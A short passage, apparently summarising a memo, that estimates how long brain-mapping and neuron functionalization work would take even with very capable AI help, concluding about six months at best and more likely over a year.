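Very capable AI could shorten the wait by correcting brain maps and designing experiments, but it could not make neurons grow faster. The memo estimates several months for functionalization, which needs cultured neurons that take one to three months to mature. A team would then have to test the method on at least one mouse before scanning a human. The whole process would take about six months if everything worked the first time, but more likely over a year.
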